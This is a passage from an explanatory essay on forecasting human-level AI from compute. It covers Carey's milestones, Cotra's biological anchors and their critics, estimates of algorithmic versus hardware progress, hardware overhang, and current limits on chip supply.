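Even at $3 million, many companies could afford to run such an experiment repeatedly. The forum author therefore thinks somebody might discover a new way to build human-level AI even if language models stop improving, and puts the chance of human-level AI within ten years in that case at about 20%. This argument depends on whether a human lifetime of learning is the right comparison. Another participant asked why the computation required shouldn't be closer to the amount evolution used, and the author agreed to give both some weight.

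### Carey's milestones

Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar comparison before training any model had taken close to a human lifetime's worth of computation. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computation used in the largest AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months. Carey pointed out that most of this growth came from higher spending, since chips were getting cheaper far more slowly. He thought even the largest companies could sustain the growth for only about two and a half more years, and considered how much computation their projects might use by then.

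*On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, describes Carey's milestones. The first is the computation a brain does in 18 years, which might be enough to produce the abilities of an 18-year-old if the software learned as well as a brain. The second is the computation a brain does in 300 years, about the time a person would need to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played before it beat its predecessor. This longer period allows for software that learns more slowly than people do. The last is the computation needed to simulate the evolution of the brain, an amount Carey thought was out of reach.

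If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 18 years and about 10^25 in 300 years. Training compute passed the 18-year figure with Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021 and the 300-year figure with GPT-4 in 2023. At the essay's estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s, GPT-4 passed the 18-year figure and Grok 4 passed the 300-year figure in 2025. The essay predicted that both milestones would be reached within two years if OpenAI's trend continued, which was too early. It also predicted that a project would pass the 18-year figure by 2024 even if the trend slowed, which was correct.

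Carey's colleague Ben Garfinkel thought OpenAI's finding was bad news for AI progress. If the advances since 2012 had needed such a huge increase in computation, further advances would probably be expensive too, and the growth in computation would soon have to slow. The essay's reply was that nobody could measure AI's abilities precisely enough to say how much the extra computation had improved them.

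AlphaGo Zero also shows that a system can need far more experience than a person without needing more computation. The essay estimates that training the program took about 10^23 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in about three years. The program could play as many games as a person would play in centuries because it used little computation on each one.

### Cotra's biological anchors

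In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a much more detailed forecast for Open Philanthropy of when an AI project could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that her test was whether the world economy would grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

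Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so Cotra estimated it using several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The table gives the figures from Epoch AI's summary, which are based on 2020 training methods.

| Anchor | What training must match | Median | Weight | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% | 20 times |
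| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10^32 FLOP | 15% | 200,000 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting from about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% | 60 million times |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples lasting from 12 days to about 30 years | 10^37 FLOP | 20% | 20 billion times |
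| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP | 10% | 2 million times |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% | 200 trillion times |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these figures are too low.

Her lifetime figure is 10,000 times the simple product of 10^15 FLOP/s and 30 years. Part of the difference comes from her guess that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a blog reader's good objection that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have suggested about the same inefficiency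 twenty years earlier or later.

Cotra also doubted a low lifetime figure because, if a lifetime's computation were enough, a project the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, would have had a substantial chance of producing transformative AI. AlphaStar played StarCraft II very well, but it was not transformative AI.

The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They assume that the finished system does about as much computation as a brain for each second's worth of experience, and has as many parameters as a network of that size usually has. The training total is then:

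FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Larger networks need more examples, and Cotra estimated how many from experiments with existing networks. The length of an example, which she called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This takes a moment for a model learning to predict the next word, but could take years for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered lengths from one second to a billion seconds, and named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

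The genome anchor assumes a much smaller network. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which fit in roughly 750 megabytes, so the network would have under a billion parameters. But Cotra assumed that evaluating each version of a "genome" would take years of experience, as it does in evolution, so the total rises back to 10^33.

For evolution, Cotra assumed an average of about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with as much computing power as a nematode worm. Spread over several hundred million years, her total of 10^41 FLOP gives each animal only several thousand FLOP/s. With Carlsmith's high estimate of 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s for a worm's 302 neurons, the total would be closer to 10^46. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* adds that Cotra's figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, so the anchor isn't a safe upper limit.

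To turn these figures into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better methods would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Combining the weighted anchors with these trends gave a 10% chance that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

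These are the dates when the computation becomes affordable. Cotra thought they were too early as short-term forecasts of when the AI would arrive, because a project would also need data, testing and perhaps a regulator's approval. She thought they were too late as long-term forecasts, because someone would probably have found a different route by then.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argued that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about those differences.

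Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders know. The amount falls every year as they learn more, but nobody can plot the curve. Biology provides one point on it, the amount evolution needed, and evolution's methods were unlike any engineer's. He also made this criticism of Moravec's forecasts. Adding the computation used in training to Moravec's calculation, as Cotra did, doesn't help if human engineers will use computation differently from both brains and evolution.

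Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's median estimate was 30 years away, which fits a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years in the future. He suspected that a model with so many adjustable numbers had just reproduced the date people found comfortable.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report's details, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he still found the method useful for setting limits. If training a huge network by brute force would work, then once a project can afford it, somebody will probably build transformative AI that way or more cheaply. The date when a project can afford it is therefore a rough upper limit, even if the eventual method looks nothing like the one Cotra described.

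He replied to Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that the method didn't force anyone to forecast 30 years. His own median forecast for transformative AI was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected it within 15. He also defended Moravec, whose 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 looked good to him compared with the usual assumption that it was nowhere near.

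The upper limit holds only if the brute-force method works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He mostly expected a scaled-up GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT-3, with decades of further invention, was a strong candidate.

The 20-watt comparison shows that a resource isn't a good yardstick just because brains use it too. But the evidence is better for computation than for energy, because networks have improved in a fairly regular way with more training computation, while giving a chip more watts for the same arithmetic only makes it hotter. This supports Cotra's decision to forecast from computation but not any particular total, and Yudkowsky's criticism on that point is hard to answer.

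### How the forecast has fared

In 2022, Cotra moved her dates earlier, to about a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. One reader pointed out that these numbers imply a surprisingly steep drop in how fast the probability rises, from 3.75 percentage points a year just before 2040 to only one point a year afterward.

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the original median looked much too late. He mainly blames Cotra's forecast for training methods, which improved far faster than she had assumed. She had said that she spent less time on this forecast than on any other main part of the model. He reports that a later version of the model gives 2030 with the growth rates observed since.

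Alexander finds that the anchors mattered less than critics expected. AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours but haven't transformed the economy, so learning from examples a few seconds long is evidently not enough. He also doubts that examples need to last for years, since most human projects don't take that long. That leaves a brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting hours or days. This anchor falls near the middle of Cotra's range, so keeping only it barely changes her dates.

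Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's criticism has a mixed record. The new approach to AI that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared, and scaling up networks has continued to work. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come well before 2050, because either the existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones. Alexander considers this reasoning basically right.

Some forecasters now estimate the computation AI will need without guessing how a brain compares with a chip. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The model uses the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research group METR, to estimate the computation required, but this approach requires the forecasters to decide how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace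 a programmer.

### Brains and networks in one ranking

A 2022 essay on an online forum treats the lifetime calculation as a general law. Its author claims that the abilities of a brain or a network are roughly proportional to the total computation it has done while learning, provided its size suits the amount of data it learns from. To test this, he ranked animals, parts of brains and AI systems by computation.

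| System | What it can do | Computation while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | Simple behaviour | 10^11 |
| DQN | Plays Atari games | 4 × 10^15 |
| Honey bee | Flies, forages and navigates | 10^17 |
| AlexNet | Classifies photographs | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | Moves and hunts | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | Plays Go at professional level | 5 × 10^20 |
| CLIP (largest version) | Performs many visual tasks | 10^21 |
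| Visual cortex of a monkey | Sees | 10^21 |
| Cat | Ambushes prey and plays | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | Uses tools and plans | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT | Makes diamond tools in the game *Minecraft* | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | Writes text | 3 × 10^23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | Understand and produce language | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | General intelligence | 10^25 |

The order looks sensible, and pairs that do similar work, such as CLIP and the monkey's visual cortex, are close together. But most of the list is hard to check, because nobody knows how to compare the intelligence of a Go program with that of a lizard. The author judged VPT to be between a cat and a raven, yet by computation it ranks above the raven. The figures for brains are also uncertain. Another online estimate puts the language areas at 10^21 to 10^22, which would place them below GPT-3.

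From this ranking, the author predicted that AI would become as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. GPT-4 passed his figure for the human brain in 2023, but it was clearly less capable than a person at most jobs. The author had allowed that new methods might also be needed. If so, computation alone doesn't determine what a system can do.

### Why models need so much more text

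A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens. At a speaking pace of 2.8 words a second, that is about two hours of speech a day for 13 years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, more than 2,000 times as many as the child hears. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the child's total.

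Even if the estimate for the child were several times too low, GPT-3 would still have trained on far more words. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day for 30 years would hear about 1.8 billion words, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. Some of GPT-3's extra text covers things that no child learns, such as dozens of languages and the details of thousands of specialist subjects. But a 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words can hold a sensible conversation, which GPT-3 often failed to do because it lost track of what had been said.

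Steven Byrnes noticed that humans and AI also differ in how much computation they use for learning compared with later work. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as that engineer then uses in a year of work. Karnofsky had suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. For models with known figures, it is lower but still far above 20. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-3 would take nearly 600 years to use as much computation as its training did, and Llama 3.1 405B would take about 30,000 years.

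One explanation is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. A baby's brain starts with structure that may make some things, perhaps including language, easy to learn. However, the genome holds only about 750 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3, so it can't contain a finished set of synapse strengths, or anything close to one. It could contain a good general plan and good rules for learning. According to the 2022 ranking, probably none of this is special to humans, since our brains look like enlarged versions of other primates' brains, and evolution had little time to redesign them.

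Another possibility is that children learn from much more than words. They see and touch the things people talk about, and can try something and watch what happens. The same author estimates that a brain takes in about 10^16 bits over a lifetime, 2,000 times the 5 × 10^12 bits in GPT-3's training text. But most of those bits come from the eyes and repeat what the eyes saw a moment before, and children born blind still learn to speak well. Sensory data probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation.

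The brain may also learn by a better method. Byrnes thinks the most important difference is that people are good at working out how to do things they have never done before. He attributes this to how brains learn from reward and the kinds of patterns they tend to look for, and doubts that it comes from storing more information. A better method would explain why a person learns more from each example, but nobody has identified it well enough to copy it.

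The brain may also make a different trade-off between size and data. If larger networks learn more from each example, as Byrnes's critics argue, a developer can reach the same performance with a large network and little text or a smaller network and a lot of text. AI companies have plenty of text but limited memory on their chips, so they choose smaller networks. The brain may be closer to the large-network case, since a child has about 10^14 synapses and little text to learn from.

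In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation with about 20 tokens per parameter. If each synapse counted as a parameter, a brain would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. Hearing that many at 2.8 words a second, day and night, would take about 17 million years. By this standard the human brain is badly undertrained even at the end of life, because evolution couldn't lengthen childhood enough to provide the data.

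Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is the main reason. If people were so undertrained, their skills should keep improving with practice, but they often level off. He also believes the brain stores much less than its synapse count suggests, and he sees no strong reason to expect a rule found for language models to apply to the cortex.

These explanations can all be partly true. If people learn quickly because of what evolution built into the brain, the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP leaves out most of the computation behind that ability, and AI developers may need more computation or text to make up for it. If the brain mainly has a better learning rule, a developer who discovered it might train a human-level system for a few million dollars.

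## Has progress come from more hardware or from better software?

The date when computers match the brain's computing power matters for forecasting AI only if AI advances roughly as fast as its hardware. Moravec believed it does, so he used an estimate of the brain's computing power to forecast when machines would reach human level.

### The claim that hardware sets the pace

In 1997 Moravec wrote that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. His main evidence was that AI made little progress during the thirty years when those computers ran at about 1 MIPS, then advanced quickly once faster machines arrived in the 1990s. For example, a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years on a 1-MIPS one.

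Chess has the longest record of progress. Between 1956 and 1997, the rating of the best programs rose from about 800, a beginner's, to over 2,700, a world champion's level. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful tuning and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. He doesn't measure how much each contributed.

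In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected slow computers to hold them back there. They had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and Moravec's examples are weak evidence about those problems. Moravec's reply restated his view without giving evidence for it. He said these researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to reproduce only conscious thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and takes enormous computing power.

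Hanson also asked whether funders should fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which 1,000 researchers start with 100-MIPS computers, human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Their computers become fast enough in year 20. With 125 researchers, who each get eight times the computing power, this happens in year 17, and with ten researchers, in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because discoveries depend partly on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

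This reply considerably weakens the original claim, because if progress depends on the number of trials, it depends on the number of researchers as well as on their machines. Hanson noted that nobody had worked out how many trials AI needed. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

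In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page that reproduces an essay by Scott Alexander, he predicted the growth in processing power almost exactly, but human-level AI didn't arrive. So hardware of that power was not enough. However, the fastest machines were used for other work, such as simulating nuclear weapons, and AI researchers got comparable power only years later.

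### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), makes a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers who build human knowledge into a program get a quick improvement and then stall, while the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that use far more computation. He thinks two kinds of method, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, can make use of almost any amount of computation.

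He gives four examples. In chess, programs that searched deeply beat programs based on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs with hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from pictures replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

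Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because the computing power available to them hardly changes during a single project, so adding knowledge seems to be the only way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that the added knowledge no longer helps and may even get in the way.

Moravec's claim can be used to predict dates, since it implies that human-level AI should come soon after affordable computers match the brain. Sutton gives no dates and doesn't mention the brain's computing power. He predicts only that the winning methods will be ones that keep improving with more computation. Finding one may take a long time. Even his vision example relies on a human idea, convolution, which applies the same small detector across the whole picture. He doesn't measure how much of any success came from the hardware.

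### How fast software improves

Researchers measure progress in software by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same performance. Grace made an early attempt in 2013, studying chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. According to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much a doubling of computer speed improved a program's rating, and credited the rest of the improvement to software. She considered her results optimistic, partly because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

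Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to train a network to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved only 11-fold over the same period.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors fitted a statistical model to the results of 230 language models. They found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year, or 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

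Estimates over longer periods are difficult because models soon get nearly every question right on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a generation share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives:

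e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

By this estimate, developers need about a sixth as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. The first two Llama generations give rates of about 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but the third gives 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates much faster algorithmic progress. The researcher chose several levels of capability, listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with less training computation than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to each list. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year in the computation needed to reach a given level, and the average, using weights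 he chose, was 60-fold. He expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

The estimates differ partly because he includes later stages of training, such as those that teach a model to reason, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. He also measures how quickly developers catch up with a level others have already reached. This should be easier than reaching it first, since they can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, agreed that threefold a year is too low for catching up. Some of the apparent gain may come from developers tuning their models for the tests.

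Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed such estimates and found that their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Fitting a trend line to a handful of models can give absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. The reviewer's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says it might change from day to day.

### Splitting a year's progress

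The formula from the 2025 benchmark paper can also show how much hardware and software each contribute. By Epoch AI's figures, the fivefold yearly growth in training computation combines a 3.5-fold rise in training costs with chips that do about 1.49 times as much per dollar. The contributions to capability each year are then:

- better software: 0.30
- more spending: 0.168 × ln(3.5) ≈ 0.21
- cheaper computing: 0.168 × ln(1.49) ≈ 0.07

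The total is 0.58, close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues observed among leading models. Better software therefore accounts for about half of the progress, and extra spending for more than a third. Cheaper computing, the trend Moravec based his forecasts on, accounts for only about an eighth. Using a single Llama generation instead of the average gives software a share of between 45% and 67%, depending on the generation.

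### Gains that appear only at large scale

This split assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence against this. They trained small language models with and without various improvements, which together raised training efficiency less than tenfold. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total was under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

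They then compared two designs at different scales. Before 2017, most language researchers used networks called LSTMs, which read text one word at a time while keeping a running summary. The transformer, introduced that year, uses attention instead. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

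Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. There, replacing LSTMs with early transformers would have saved 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold came from following DeepMind's 2022 rule for matching text to network size, since an earlier recipe from OpenAI had made networks too large for their data. All the other improvements contributed only 2.6-fold:

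352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of this gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure. Better data, or small improvements that nobody has counted, might explain the difference.

These results make the contributions of hardware and software hard to separate. Better software made developers with the largest computers thousands of times more efficient, but they would have gained far less from it without buying more hardware. At 10^16 FLOP, better software raised efficiency perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware doubling every two years.

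The rate of software progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains larger and larger transformers without changing the design. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of a standard transformer.

Their LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They may also have underrated LSTMs, which researchers have spent much less effort tuning at large scale. But the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain even if the difference between the trends were a quarter larger or smaller than measured.

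They didn't test improvements in training data, which may matter more than anything they did test. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs and public text collections from different years. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data improved efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better designs.

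Multiplying these figures gives a 44-fold gain, but when Patel and Han changed the data and the design together, the gain was only about 15-fold. They also think that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. In their view, better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since older designs become unstable or run out of memory. This is another kind of software progress that helps only with more hardware.

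Sutton's lesson fits the transformer well, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation. It fits the data result less well, because people made many of the choices about which text to train the models on, although some of the best filters for choosing text are themselves trained networks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Classifying photographs, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
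| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models compared with LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on many tests | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up, including later stages of training | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | The reviewer's best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

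### What older computers could have done

If better software reduces the need for hardware, older computers could have done more with today's methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a test in which new programs for solving logic problems performed as well on hardware from 1999 as old programs did on hardware from 2019.

AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train. A 100-MIPS personal computer from 1997 did about 2.3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, by the conversion that Grace quotes, so it would have needed 69 years. The methods of 2019, which needed 1/44 as much computation, would have cut this to about 19 months. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have trained AlexNet in six days even with the original method, though nobody then had the million labelled photographs used in the training.

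A good example of better software for language is gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2025. Epoch AI reports that it does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects, after the same amount of training computation. It also has only about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-3. Even if it used all of them for every token, it would need 4 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The best supercomputer of 1997, at 10^12 FLOP/s, could do enough arithmetic for 25 tokens a second, several times the speed of speech. The model takes up 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and by Moravec's account such a machine could have 1,000 gigabytes of memory.

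Training a language model with the 3 × 10^23 FLOP used for GPT-3 would have taken nearly 10,000 years in 1997, at 10^12 FLOP/s. In 2011, Japan's K computer could have done it in about a year. The best supercomputers therefore had enough power to run a good small language model about 14 years before any of them could have trained one in a year.

These comparisons somewhat overstate what older hardware could have achieved, because developers often train small models on the answers of larger ones, and the small model's total leaves out the computation used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model, BERT, and took 3% as much computation to train.

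### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough hardware for a capability and only the software is missing. It builds up as companies buy chips for other purposes. When somebody develops the missing software, they don't have to wait for better computers, and they can run many copies of it at once.

The longer it takes to discover how to build human-level AI, the more computing power will be available to run it. If it needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the fastest supercomputer in 2008 could have run one copy, while the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could in principle run 20 million. A method that needed little computation could also spread widely, because small companies could afford to use it.

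Current language models leave a smaller overhang for training, because developers use large new data centres soon after building them. But once a model exists, the hardware that trained it can run many copies at once. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, requires nearly 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s if it lasts 100 days. That is enough computing power for more than ten million simultaneous conversations with a model the size of Mistral Large 4, though memory limits would reduce the number in practice.

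The amount of hardware needed depends on the software, so an overhang can also appear suddenly if someone discovers a much more efficient method, even without new chips.

### Are ideas the missing part?

Some researchers think hardware has been sufficient for years. Yudkowsky has suggested that, with enough understanding, human-level AI could run on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer did about 30 MIPS and, by Moravec's usual ratio of memory to speed, would have had about 30 megabytes of memory. Even Byrnes's low estimate of what a person knows, 10 gigabytes, is more than 300 times that. The claim can therefore be true only if human-level intelligence needs far less stored knowledge than a person has, and there is no direct evidence for that.

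Byrnes makes a more moderate claim about hardware. In his 2025 essay on a "brain in a box in a basement", he argues that human-level AI will probably come from a new method, closer to how the brain learns, which a small group could run on a modest number of chips. He expects very little time between the first unimpressive versions and a system far more capable than people, because the hardware would already be available.

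Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks in the 1980s, argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence however large they become. In his view, learning to predict text doesn't give a system a good enough model of the physical world or the ability to plan. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also expects new ideas to matter more. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026.

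The opposing view is that people find good ideas only when computing is cheap enough for many trials. For example, LeCun's own field had convolutional networks in the 1980s, but training AlexNet on a 1-MIPS computer would have taken nearly 7,000 years. Researchers could test small versions, but they couldn't find out how well large ones would work.

The transformer is an even better example, because its advantage may disappear in small experiments. Epoch AI interprets results from Gundlach and colleagues as showing that the transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend holds at smaller scales, the two designs would be equally efficient at about 10^13 FLOP, which a 1-MIPS computer would need two months to perform. A researcher who had invented the transformer in the 1980s could have tested it for weeks and concluded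 that it was no better than the alternatives.

Moravec was more optimistic. He estimated that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures, and argued that engineers should therefore be able to find intelligence with a feasible amount of trial and error. But engineers can't run anywhere near 10^18 experiments at the scale of a modern language model, so they would have to learn far more from each one than evolution did.

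Both views can be true of the past. Researchers may need a lot of computing power to discover a method and much less to use it afterwards, as the 44-fold fall in the computing power needed to match AlexNet suggests. But the two views lead to different expectations about the next method. A small group could find it at any time if its advantage shows up in small experiments, but the companies with the most chips will probably find it first if the advantage appears only in very large ones.

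The clearest evidence that ideas are missing would be a system that learned language from about as many words as a child hears, or that matched people at most jobs after training with no more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs ten or a hundred times larger that hardly improved the models would also support this view. It would suggest instead that hardware determines the pace of progress if progress slowed whenever growth in computing power slowed, or if developers with few chips fell steadily behind despite knowing the same methods.

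Recent evidence supports both answers. Epoch AI's reviewer notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data is the most likely reason. Reasoning models are another software advance. Since they appeared in September 2024, Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that reasoning helps as much as using ten times the computation in the main stage of training. But these models produce far more text for each answer, so part of the improvement comes from using more hardware every time they run.

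## What does the supply of hardware still limit?

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, enough hardware to match the brain's arithmetic rents for $4.50 an hour. AI companies still compete for chips, and rental prices rose during 2026, because companies that build or sell AI want more than one brain's worth. A company is short of hardware whenever another chip would be worth more to it than the chip costs, however many brains its chips already equal. What runs short first depends on what the company wants to do.

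### Larger training runs

If training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest one of November 2026 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could do in about twelve weeks. A year later the same trend calls for 2 × 10^28 FLOP. To finish that in twelve weeks as well, a developer would need:

- 7.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the five leading developers had between them at the end of 2025
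- 4.7 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency, about the output of five large nuclear reactors
- more than $60 billion at Nebius's rental price

A large company would pay less than that, and newer chips will need less power. Even so, money and electricity look like tighter limits than the number of chips, since manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also name power and capital as possible limits on future growth in computing, along with the growth of the wider economy. A developer can reduce the power needed at any one time or place by spreading a run over several sites or letting it take longer.

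### Research experiments

Developers also use chips to find out which ideas work. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. Running for a year at 40% of their peak, they would do:

870,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP

That is about 11,000 human lifetimes of computation by Carlsmith's best guess, so OpenAI could test thousands of ideas at the scale of a lifetime. But it is only enough for 22 training runs the size of Grok 4's, or about three of the size that the trend gives for late 2026. The supply of chips therefore leaves researchers very few chances to test whether an idea works in the largest models, and this limit gets tighter as those models grow.

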